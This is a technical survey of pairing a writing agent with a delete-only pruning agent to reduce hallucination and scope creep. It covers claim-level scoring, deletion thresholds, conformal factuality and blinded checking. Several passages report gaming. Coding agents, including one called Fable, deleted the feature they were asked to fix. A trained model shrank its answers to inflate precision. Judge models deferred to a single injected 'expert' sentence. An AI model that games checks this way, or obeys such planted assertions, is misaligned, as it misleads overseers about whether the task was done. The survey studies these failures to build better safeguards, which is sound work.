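# Pairing an Agent That Writes with an Agent That Deletes: Does Opposition Reduce Hallucination and Scope Creep?

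## Proposers, pruners and how their output is scored

An AI agent writes a one-paragraph summary of a bridge inspection report. A second agent compares the summary with the report and can only delete sentences, not reword them, add missing ones or send the draft back with comments. This is the simplest form of a design in which one language model adds content and another, or a second copy of the same one, removes it. The design is meant to reduce invented claims and content that nobody asked for in the final text.

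The *proposer* is the agent that writes, though papers also call it the generator, solver, author or main agent. The *pruner* is the agent meant to find and remove what doesn't belong. It judges *claims*, which are statements small enough to be true, false or unsupported on their own. The sentence "Inspectors found corrosion in two bearings and want both replaced within five years" contains at least two claims.

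If the draft adds that heavy lorries caused the corrosion, but the inspectors' report gives no cause, that claim is *unfaithful content*, meaning that it contradicts or is not supported by the source or instructions the agent was given. It may still be true. "Salt slows the corrosion of steel" is a *factual error* because it contradicts established knowledge. It would still be an error if it appeared in the inspectors' report, although a summary that repeated it would then be faithful. *Hallucination* is the general word for both unfaithful content and factual errors. If the draft then closes with advice on how the city might pay for repairs, that is *scope creep*, an addition or change that the task did not ask for, whether or not it is correct.

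Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, draw the same distinction between factuality and faithfulness. Calling metformin the first-line drug for type 1 diabetes is a factuality error, because it is the first-line drug for type 2. Saying a patient has a history of heart failure is a faithfulness error if the discharge notes mention none. These categories are less distinct in code. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, count output that doesn't match the intent of the request as hallucination, and concede that hallucinations are hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. But an agent that is asked to fix a date bug and also renames six functions may have written nothing false. It helps to treat scope creep separately, because the pruner can detect it only by checking the request,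 while it checks whether a claim is supported against the source.

### Why split the roles

An agent working alone has to be both complete and accurate, and these goals conflict because every extra sentence may cover something the reader needs but is also another chance to be wrong. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of research agents revising their own reports, found that when an agent called LC ODR reflected on its draft, the new version made notably more claims without a proportional rise in supported claims. The study attributes the agent's weaker citations to this.

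Models also tend to leave errors in their own text uncorrected. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that do no extended reasoning, planting the same error once in the user's message and once in the model's own answer. The measure is one minus the ratio of accuracy on the model's own answer to accuracy on the user's message, so 100% would mean that a model never fixes in its own answer an error it can fix in a user's. The average was 64.5%. This suggests that a second agent would help considerably with planted errors, but the benefit may be much smaller for errors that models really make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

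In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judge models scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. A pruner may therefore be harsher when the draft is attributed to another agent, even if the same model plays both roles.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a commonsense quiz after one round. Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these arose because the experimenters used the correct answer to decide when to stop, which prevented the model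 from changing an answer that was already right. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K when the correct answer was used this way. The models could not reliably tell whether their reasoning was sound without that help.

Later work has softened this considerably. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran newer models on six benchmarks. With results pooled across models, the second answer beat the first on every benchmark. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. On logic puzzles where a model can test its solution against the formula, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. They did not test summarisation or long-form writing, where a pruner would do much of its work. Training also helps. Tsui cut the blind spot by 76% by fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction.

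A second pass still breaks things as well as repairing them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that accuracy fell in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks, then

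change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% accuracy on BoolQ. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers (122) and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones (159), but its accuracy still fell because it had far more right answers to begin with. Any pruner faces the same risk, because a better proposer gives it more good text to damage.

Adding a second agent does not help by itself. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming problems whether it had no review, criticised its own code, or had its code reviewed by a separate call to the same model. What the second agent looks at and what it can do must matter more than the number of agents.

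### Three kinds of pipeline

In a *critic-reviser pipeline*, one agent comments on a draft and another rewrites it in response. Qiu and Gill go on to build an elaborate version, in which a reviewer reads the code, a critic challenges the review, and the two argue for up to five rounds while the code stays frozen. Then the main agent edits. The reviewer and critic use the code itself as evidence, so far as they can point to it, but the main agent makes the final decision about the text because it chooses how to act on their comments.

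In a *red-team pipeline*, one agent is told to refute or break what another has produced. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes one for finding software defects. Several agents search in parallel for candidate bugs, starting from the latest stable release and a brief on past vulnerabilities. Each candidate then passes through four stages in which the system tries increasingly hard to refute it. Only survivors go forward for disclosure, so the attackers decide which findings are kept. Although they remove whole findings rather than sentences, they are closer to pruners than most critics are.

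*Verifier pipelines* check each claim against a source, a test or a rule, and the claim passes or fails. In *MARCH* (2026), a Solver answers a question from retrieved documents. A second agent, which MARCH calls the "Proposer", splits the answer into claims and writes a question for each, though in this report's terms the Solver is the proposer. A Checker then answers those questions from the same documents without seeing what the Solver wrote. The verdict depends on whether the two sets of answers agree, and neither the Solver nor the Checker can argue against a mismatch.

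### Has anyone tested a delete-only agent?

The pairing of a writer with a deleter has no settled name, and papers describe it as review, repair, self-check or refutation. Most of the critics they test can ask for additions as well as cuts. The critic in Adversarial Review can raise problems that the reviewer missed. In *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for clinical summaries, the fixing agent handles unsupported or incomplete content, so it may add as well as cut. If such a system improves a text, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from deletion.

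No study appears to have isolated an agent that opposes the proposer and can only delete. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) report the closest experiment in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 916 answers that a detector had flagged, split them into 7,926 claims, and had a language model score each claim against the source document. One version of the system deleted every claim that scored below a fixed cut-off, another tried to replace those claims with passages from the source, and a third tried to rewrite them, with substitution and deletion as fallbacks. All three used the same scores, so any difference in results comes from how they treated the low-scoring claims.

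Deletion removed the most hallucination. According to the main judge model's ratings, the share of answers with unsupported content fell by 39 percentage points under deletion and 28 under rewriting. Two other judges' ratings put the treatments in the same order, but by one judge's ratings the drops were only 4.3 and 1.5 points, so the ranking is much more reliable than the size of the reductions. Deletion also kept less of the text, 64.3% compared with 80.1% for rewriting, because it can remove supported claims along with unsupported ones. For example, one answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible 15-year sentence but not the date. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept the 15 years.

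The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues can't say whether those edits caught errors the annotators missed or damaged sound answers, because the judge models disagreed with the annotators about most of them. Their pruner is a verifier with a drop rule. It isn't rewarded for deletions, and the proposer never responds to them, so the experiment provides good evidence about what deletion does to a text but none about the effect of opposition.

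*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also uses a judge that only deletes, but applies it while the agent is working. At each turn, the judge removes reasoning that is repetitive or padded, and the agent continues from what is left. On both SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues, and MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, these cuts lowered the agent's success rate much less than removing all its reasoning did. However, the judge targets waste, which can include true statements.

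### Scoring what is left

Most studies of long texts score them claim by claim, a method that *FActScore* (2023) set out. A model splits the text into claims and checks each against a knowledge source. If the source supports *S* of the *T* claims, the text's score is its *precision*, *S*/*T*, and its unsupported share is 1 − *S*/*T*. Jang and colleagues follow the same steps but also drop near-duplicate claims, separate claims that a reference contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts, and average the rate over answers so that long answers don't dominate.

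*OpenFActScore* (2025) states that the method assumes that whether a source supports a claim is not open to debate, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim counts equally. The last assumption suits a bridge inspection poorly, because the number of corroded bearings matters more than the date of the visit. The choice of source also affects the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues checked claims in biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, and precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length.

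More seriously, a pruner can reduce the unsupported share to zero by deleting most of the text. Suppose the bridge summary makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, and the report contains 10 facts the reader needs.

| Version of the summary | Claims left | Unsupported share | Needed facts present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 12 | 25% | 8 of 10 |
| Only the 3 unsupported claims struck | 9 | 0% | 8 of 10 |
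| Everything struck but one safe claim | 1 | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| Everything struck | 0 | none to count | 0 of 10 |

An empty text can score perfectly on this measure because it contains no unsupported claims. Strictly, the share is zero divided by zero, so the scorer has to choose a value. Amatya and colleagues show how much this choice matters. One of their models, trained with a method called FAITH, had drifted towards one-word answers. On one benchmark, its precision was 0.101 if answers with no claims scored zero and 0.781 if they were left out. On biographies, it made 0.6 claims per answer, against 27.6 for the untrained model. It had the best precision of any model tested, but the worst score once coverage was also counted.

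The remedy is to measure omissions, usually as *recall*, the share of the needed facts that the text contains. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts a list of reference facts from retrieved documents, has a model rate each for relevance and salience, and counts how many the text covers, optionally giving more weight to the important ones. On one set of long-form prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. Most work still reports precision alone, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which also argues that a flat list of claims can't represent order or grouping. This matters for a pruner because deleting a sentence may leave the "this" that opens the next one with nothing to refer to, even though every remaining claim still passes.

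Precision doesn't detect scope creep. Amatya and colleagues found true but off-topic claims in about two fifths of long answers, and the standard scorers credit these like any other true claim. A pruner can even lower the score by removing one. In the bridge draft, this would reduce precision from 9 in 12 (75%) to 8 in 11 (about 73%). Amatya and colleagues recommend scores that account for relevance, reported with claim counts and how often a model declines to answer.

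Scoring also has to check whether the task was completed, because an agent can eliminate a defect by deleting the feature that contains it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents had to fix any problems that a proposed change introduced, and they often removed the feature that the change was meant to add. Anthropic's Fable model did this in 44 of 125 runs, but it stopped entirely when an external checker reported removed features back to it. Task success can't replace the other measures, since the clinical systems that Jang and colleagues tested often scored better on the task without hallucinating less. Their study leaves out omissions, where a finding that belongs in the record is missing, which they describe as carrying the opposite clinical risk.

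## Deciding which claims to delete

To prune the bridge summary, an agent splits the draft into claims, estimates the probability *p* that the source supports each one, deletes the claims whose *p* is too low, and repairs the remaining text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, built such a pruner by prompting GPT-4 to split answers into claims and merge the remaining claims back into prose. Much of the later work on deletion builds on their design.

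### Splitting and scoring the claims

Claims have to be small enough that deleting a false detail doesn't also delete true ones. Suppose the draft says that inspectors found corrosion in two bearings and want both replaced within five years, but the inspection report allows ten. A pruner that judges whole sentences would delete the correct finding about corrosion along with the wrong deadline.

Splitting can also strip a claim of its qualifier. If the report and the draft both say that the deck is safe for cars but not for lorries above 20 tonnes, a careless splitter may produce the claim "the deck is safe". A strict checker will reject this claim, and the pruner will delete something that was true in the draft, while a lenient checker will pass it, and the final text may then imply that the deck is safe for heavy lorries. Each claim therefore has to include its own subject, date and conditions.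 In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) rewrite claims to make sense out of context before a model labels them true or false.

Mohri and Hashimoto estimated *p* either by asking GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim or by having it answer the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers repeated the claim. Counting gave more promising results. But neither method checks claims against a source, so a mistake that the model makes every time will score well.

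In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that more true claims survived on a set of maths problems when the scoring model had a reference text. Asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several responses helped. Larger models weren't reliably better scorers. In the Qwen3 family, a 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one. On biographies, a still smaller model, trained only to judge whether one text follows from another, matched or beat the prompted language models. A pruner that has the source can apparently be a much smaller model than the proposer.

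A score can be read as a probability only if, for example, about 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are supported. Scores from language models seldom meet this standard. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in claims from 0 to 1, and the ratings clustered on a few values. One can correct the scores with a set of claims that people have already checked. If only 60% of the checked claims that score 0.9 are supported, the pruner should treat a score of 0.9 as 0.6.

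### Setting the threshold

The threshold depends on how bad a false claim is compared with how useful a true one is. Let a true claim in the final text be worth *b*, let a false one cost *c*, and let a deleted claim count for nothing. (For a summary, "true" here means that the source supports the claim.) Keeping a claim then has an expected value of *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the pruner should keep the claim when this is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule:

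keep the claim if *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If the pruner puts the probability that heavy lorries caused the corrosion at 0.7, keeping the claim has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the pruner deletes it. At a probability of 0.9, the expected value would be 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and the pruner would keep it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*. When a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.5, and when it does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.95. The ratio can vary by claim, so the pruner can be stricter about the ones that matter most. The rule also covers scope creep. A claim that nobody asked for has a *b* of zero, which puts the threshold at 1, so the pruner should delete it even if it is certainly true.

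### The error rate after pruning

Pruners make mistakes in both directions. Let *h* be the share of claims in the draft that are false, *s* the share of those false claims that the pruner catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly deletes. Then

error rate after pruning = *h*(1 − *s*) / [*h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator represents the false claims that survive, and the denominator represents all the claims that survive. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, with *h* = 0.2, *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1. The pruner deletes 14 of the 20 false claims and 8 of the 80 true ones, leaving 6 false claims and 72 true ones. The error rate falls from 20% to about 7.7% (6 of 78), but the draft loses 10% of its true claims. If *s* and *f* were equal, the pruner would be deleting at random and the error rate wouldn't change.

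The same pruner does worse on a better draft. With *h* = 0.02, it would delete 1.4 false claims and 9.8 true ones from every 100, so seven out of eight deletions would be mistakes. Pruning is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, *h* × *s* × *c*, is greater than the value it destroys, (1 − *h*) × *f* × *b*. For *s* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1 and *c* = 4*b*, that requires an initial error rate above about 3.4%.

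A second pruner with the same *s* and *f* would reduce the 7.7% to 2.7% only if the two made independent mistakes. Two copies of one model probably would not.

### Combining precision with recall

F1, the usual way to combine precision and recall into one number, is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a pruner can't get a good F1 by deleting nearly everything. The table gives the F1 and net value of each of the four versions of the bridge summary from the previous section. Net value adds 1 for each supported claim and subtracts 4 for each unsupported one.

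| Version of the summary | Precision | Recall | F1 | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 75% | 80% | 0.77 | −3 |
| Only the 3 unsupported claims struck | 100% | 80% | 0.89 | 9 |
| Everything struck but one safe claim | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 1 |
| Everything struck | none to count | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The properly pruned version ranks first on both measures. The draft is a close second by F1, but by net value it ranks below an empty page, because its three unsupported claims do more harm than its nine supported ones do good. F1 has no term for how much harm an error does, so it is a poor measure for choosing a pruner if a false claim is considered four times as bad as a true one is good.

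Chen and colleagues measure the damage from deletion more directly. Their "power" is the average share of true claims that survive, which corresponds to 1 − *f*. They also report how many answers still contain any claims after filtering, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. Their most useful measure is how many of the drafts that had enough correct information before filtering still have enough afterward. This separates information the pruner deleted from information the proposer never supplied.

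### Conformal factuality

The threshold rule needs a price for errors and scores that behave like probabilities. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, *conformal factuality*, needs neither. The user chooses a probability, say 90%, and the pruner removes low-scoring claims until the whole of what remains is correct with at least that probability. The cut-off comes from a calibration set:

1. Collect *n* questions like those the system will face, have the proposer answer them, and split the answers into claims.
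2. Score every claim with the pruner's usual method, and have people or a trusted checker label each one true or false.
3. For each answer, write down the highest score that any false claim received. Any cut-off at or above this value removes all the false claims in that answer.
4. Sort these *n* values from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the failure rate the user will tolerate.
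5. In every new answer, delete all claims that score at or below that value.

This relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new question and the calibration questions come from the same pool, so that their order carries no information. The highest-scoring false claim in a new answer is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, and the chance that it falls at or below position *k* is *k*/(*n* + 1). With 30 calibration answers and a 90% target, *k* is 28 (0.9 × 31 = 27.9, rounded up), and 28/31 is just over 90%. If the required position is beyond the end of the list, as it is at a 95% target with fewer than 19 calibration answers, the pruner has to delete everything.

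The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor. If false claims often outscore true ones, the cut-off rises, and the pruner deletes more true claims to remove the false ones.

The target also applies to whole answers, which makes it much stricter than it sounds. If an answer makes ten claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. For that chance to reach 80%, each claim would need about a 98% chance of being true.

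### How much text it removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 inputs from each of three datasets and labelling the claims themselves. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and around half of the claims survived. On maths problems, GPT-4 was already right about three quarters of the time, and removing only about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and his supposed award nominations, but was still usable because it kept his profession, his newspaper and his books.

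Later results at stricter targets look much worse. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to systems that search for documents in several steps before answering. At a 95% target, the method kept between 4% and 31% of claims, depending on the model and dataset. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 96% of answers counted as fully supported, but that figure includes empty answers, which the method counts as correct. Only 9.7% of answers had any text left, and about 72% of those were fully supported.

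A newer model keeps more text, though still not much at 95%. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), an agent decides for itself when to search again. These are the figures for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document:

| Dataset | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
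| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| HotpotQA | 80% | 98% | 93% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

Part of this loss comes from the set-up. Rehman and Yeh calibrate on 30 answers, and at a 95% target *k* is then 30, the last place in the list. The highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set therefore fixes the cut-off for every answer. Their scores are also a weak signal, because they measure how similar a claim is to the retrieved passages. "Corrosion in three bearings" would score nearly as high against the inspection report as "corrosion in two bearings".

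Better scoring doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six ways of scoring claims from a model's own token probabilities and used the best one. At a target of only 80%, their pruner still deleted about 82% of the correct claims written by Mistral 7B and 81% of those by Gemma-3 12B. In both cases *f* is about 0.8, compared with 0.1 in the worked example above.

A more accurate proposer makes fewer false claims that would raise the cut-off, so fewer claims have to be deleted. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which filters descriptions of images, GPT-4o-mini needed far fewer deletions than the less accurate models to reach the same target.

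### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee is an average over all questions, so results can differ widely between topics. Rubashevskii and colleagues used one cut-off for eight topics, aiming for 80% of answers to be fully correct after filtering. Mistral 7B reached 86% on inventions but only 73% on landmarks, and Gemma-3 12B reached 65% on artworks. They then trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the cut-off should be. This brought Mistral's inventions and landmarks to 81% and 79%, and cut the average deviation from the target from 3.6 points to 0.9. It did not keep more text overall, because the pruner deleted more where it had been too lenient and less where it had been too strict.

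A mismatch between the calibration set and real use does more damage. Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set could bring results back to the target, but it left many more answers empty. Raising the cut-off does not fix scores that don't separate true claims from false ones, as *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also concludes.

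If a proposer working against a pruner learns which kinds of claim get through, its new drafts no longer resemble the calibration set, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Someone would have to label new claims and recalibrate every time the proposer changed.

### Deleting, correcting or hedging

The pruner could correct a faulty claim instead of deleting it, to keep whatever was right about it. A corrected claim is a new claim, with its own probability *q* of being true, so the threshold rule applies to it too. Correction beats deletion only if *q* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *c* is four times *b*, the correction has to be more than 80% likely to be true.

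In *HalluClean*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) test a system in which a model plans how to check a text, follows the plan step by step, and decides whether the text contains a hallucination. If it does, the model rewrites the text, guided by its own analysis. The system uses no outside knowledge beyond the task input. They measure the success of corrections by how far hallucinations fell, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and by how many revisions came close in meaning to a reference answer, according to an automatic similarity score.

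With GPT-3.5-turbo, hallucinations in question answering fell by 72.5%, but only 25.5% of revisions matched the reference. The two figures were 59.5% and 59.0% for summaries, and 89.0% and 83.0% for dialogue. The gap in question answering suggests that many revisions removed the error without supplying the right answer. This makes sense because the model sees only a question and a wrong answer, so it must already know the right one, whereas when summarising it can check the document. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the summaries were corrected. Most of a summary stays the same when one detail changes, so even a poor correction can score as similar to the reference.

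Correcting doesn't avoid false alarms either. On summaries, HalluClean's detector had 69.2% accuracy and an F1 of 65.9%. If half of the test summaries contained hallucinations, these figures imply that it caught about 60% of the bad summaries and flagged about 21% of the good ones. In the error-rate formula, *s* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.21 would reduce an initial error rate of 20% only to about 11%. A corrector would rewrite the flagged good summaries rather than discard them, which is better if the rewrite is faithful but worse if it introduces something false.

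Mulakkayala and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their experiment, deletion removed more hallucination, while rewriting kept more text. Correction makes most sense when the source contains the right answer and the system can check the new claim against it, but deletion is the safer default when there is no source.

Hedging means keeping a claim but weakening it, as in "heavy lorries may have caused the corrosion". This makes the claim less useful if true and less harmful if false. Suppose hedging reduces *b* from 1 to 0.5 and *c* from 4 to 0.5. It is then best to delete the claim when *p* is below 0.5, hedge it between 0.5 and 0.875, and state it plainly above that. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that hedging can be worthwhile across a wide range of *p* where a delete-only pruner would have to delete the claim or leave it unchanged. The risk is that a proposer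 could hedge everything, since a claim that something "may" be true is very hard to prove wrong.

Making a claim less specific is a more rigorous way to hedge. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from the full address of the farm where he was born, and a checker can still mark it true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows this, but the pruner they tested only removes claims.

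### Repairing what remains

After deletion, the pruner has a list of claims, which a language model usually turns back into prose. The model can invent new claims in the process. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for the finished text assumes that merging neither adds nor removes a claim, and they suggest showing the list beside the text so that readers can check the merge. Emmenegger and colleagues object more bluntly that repairing filtered text with a model brings back the risk of fabrication that the filter was meant to remove. The obvious precaution is to run the merged text through the claim check again.

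Deleting a claim can mislead readers even when the merge is perfect. Suppose the draft says that inspectors found no cracks in the north span and could not reach the south span. If the pruner deletes the second claim because its score was low, the first is still true, but readers will probably assume that the inspectors checked the whole bridge. This deletion doesn't lower precision, but it does lower recall if somebody listed the unreachable span as a needed fact.

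Deleting one step of an argument or calculation can remove the support for later steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a solution about points on a line. The ordinary method removed the false steps, but it also removed a true one, the second expression for the slope, and kept the next step, which set the two slopes equal. Every remaining claim was correct on its own, but the solution no longer made sense.

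To address this, they have GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which, and they keep a claim only if they also keep the claims it depends on. They calibrate the cut-off on these connected groups instead of on single claims. On maths problems, they reached 90% factuality under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the claims. This is a far better trade-off than in the question-answering results above, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

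Emmenegger and colleagues filter whole answers instead of deleting claims. They draw 20 complete answers from Llama-3.3-70B, discard any whose combined claim scores fall below a calibrated cut-off, and either return one of the remaining answers or say that the model doesn't know. On maths, the deletion method very often produced incomplete solutions once the target reached about 60%, while the answers from their own method became more complete as the target rose. A biography is still worth reading with half its facts missing, unlike most proofs with half their steps missing, and the results for biographies were less clear-cut. When the system did answer, its biographies were better than the pruned ones, but when refusals were included, the judge model preferred the heavily pruned text.

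## What the pruner can see and when it checks

In the error-rate formula, the catch rate *s* and the false-alarm rate *f* depend on which model does the pruning, what it reads before it judges a claim, and how many other agents have reworked the claim by then.

### Why hide the draft

Suppose the inspection report describes corrosion in two bearings and the draft lists three. A pruner that reads the draft first has "three" in its context when it turns to the report, and if the report covers many bearings over many pages, it may well find three passages that seem to fit. A pruner that gets only the question "How many bearings had corrosion?", without the draft, has to count them in the report. If it answers "two", comparing that answer with the draft exposes the error.

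Experiments on AI judges suggest that this worry is justified. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models the full record of another agent's task, along with tools for inspecting the files and databases it had worked on. They then added one sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The sentence contained no evidence, but it overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the run as a failure. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges (67% for one, 75% for the other), the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

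These rates don't carry over directly, because a draft is not a note about the verdict. But a draft is a series of confident assertions, and assertions moved the judges most. Stating that a fault was present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for it. False reports of failure also did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. A pruner told at the start that the draft is full of errors may therefore delete too much.

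In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) tested whether it matters if a model sees a claim before or after answering a question itself, using 53 questions and one frontier model. When Liu restricted the model's ability to check claims, it adopted a wrong claim 54.2% of the time if it saw the claim first, and 31.6% if it had already committed to its own answer. With its full ability to check, it adopted a wrong claim it saw first only 4.2% of the time. Liu treats the results as exploratory because a planned check on tool use failed. The prompts for the two orders also differed in length, which may explain part of the gap between 54.2% and 31.6%. If the results hold up, access to evidence matters more than order, although order still matters a good deal when evidence is scarce.

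### How MARCH works

The idea of hiding the draft goes back to *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues. In their method, a model writes an answer, plans questions that would test it, answers those questions separately, and then revises. *MARCH* builds the same idea into a training method. Its "Proposer" role appears below as the claim splitter.

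1. The Solver writes an answer from the retrieved documents.
2. The claim splitter gets the answer. It writes a question about each important number in it, and records that number as the expected reply.
3. The Checker gets the questions and the documents, but neither the Solver's answer nor the expected replies. It has to cite evidence for each reply or state that it cannot answer.
4. The Checker repeats this several times, and its most common reply to each question counts.
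5. A fixed rule compares the Checker's replies with the expected ones. A single mismatch earns the whole answer a penalty, an all-or-nothing rule that also gives the Solver a reason to make fewer claims.

One model plays all three roles under different instructions, and reinforcement learning then updates it on both the Solver's text and the Checker's. The training needs no reference answers.

*MARCH* therefore never deletes a claim. It uses the mismatches to train the model to write differently, and the benchmarks measure the trained model's output. The results are direct evidence about blinded checking as a training signal, but only indirect evidence about how well a blinded pruner would do.

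The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One version trained on biomedical questions and another on general questions that need facts from several documents.

| Benchmark | Base model | Biomedical training | General training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth and FaithBench (answers consistent with the documents) | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| FACTS Grounding (answers fully supported by one long document) | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
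| ContextualJudgeBench (picking the better of two answers) | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Three sets of multi-document questions (correct answers) | 19.3% | 35.7% | 37.8% |

On FACTS Grounding, the biomedical version scored above GPT-4o (79.2%) and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash (86.6%), both much larger models. A second base model, Qwen3-8B, gained about 11 points on average across seven tests.

These gains are large, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. The researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks, which inflates the result. They also give the base score for one part of RAGTruth, writing text from data tables, as 48.67% in one place and 28.67% in another. On the multi-document questions, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a general-purpose reward model and no Checker,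 helped more than MARCH did, raising the base model from 19.3% to 44.7% in one setting and 48.7% in the other. Adding MARCH to it raised each score by another five points.

The ablations compare training only the Solver with training both the Solver and the Checker. Training both helped mainly with the multi-document questions, where the average rose from 31.6% to 37.8% with general data. It helped less with hallucination. The average of the RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding scores rose by about four points with biomedical data but changed by less than a point with general data, where FACTS Grounding alone fell from 80.1% to 76.6%.

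No ablation lets the Checker read the draft while keeping everything else the same. The gains may come largely from hiding the draft, or mostly from rewarding the model for numbers that match its documents.

### What a blinded checker misses

MARCH's claim splitter is instructed to write only questions that a bare number can answer. In one worked case, the Solver's answer covers seven features of a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe, and the claim splitter turns it into five questions, all about percentages. None of them tests the claims that patients do not respond to the drug levodopa or that the disease is associated with eating soursop.

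Numbers are still a sensible place to start. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that the remaining errors in its system were mostly real values in the wrong place, rather than invented ones. For example, a threshold might come from an older guideline or apply to a neighbouring group of patients. A checker that compared numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved evidence would have caught four of the five errors found in one probe. Five is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the bridge example, where "within five years" and "within ten years" are equally fluent.

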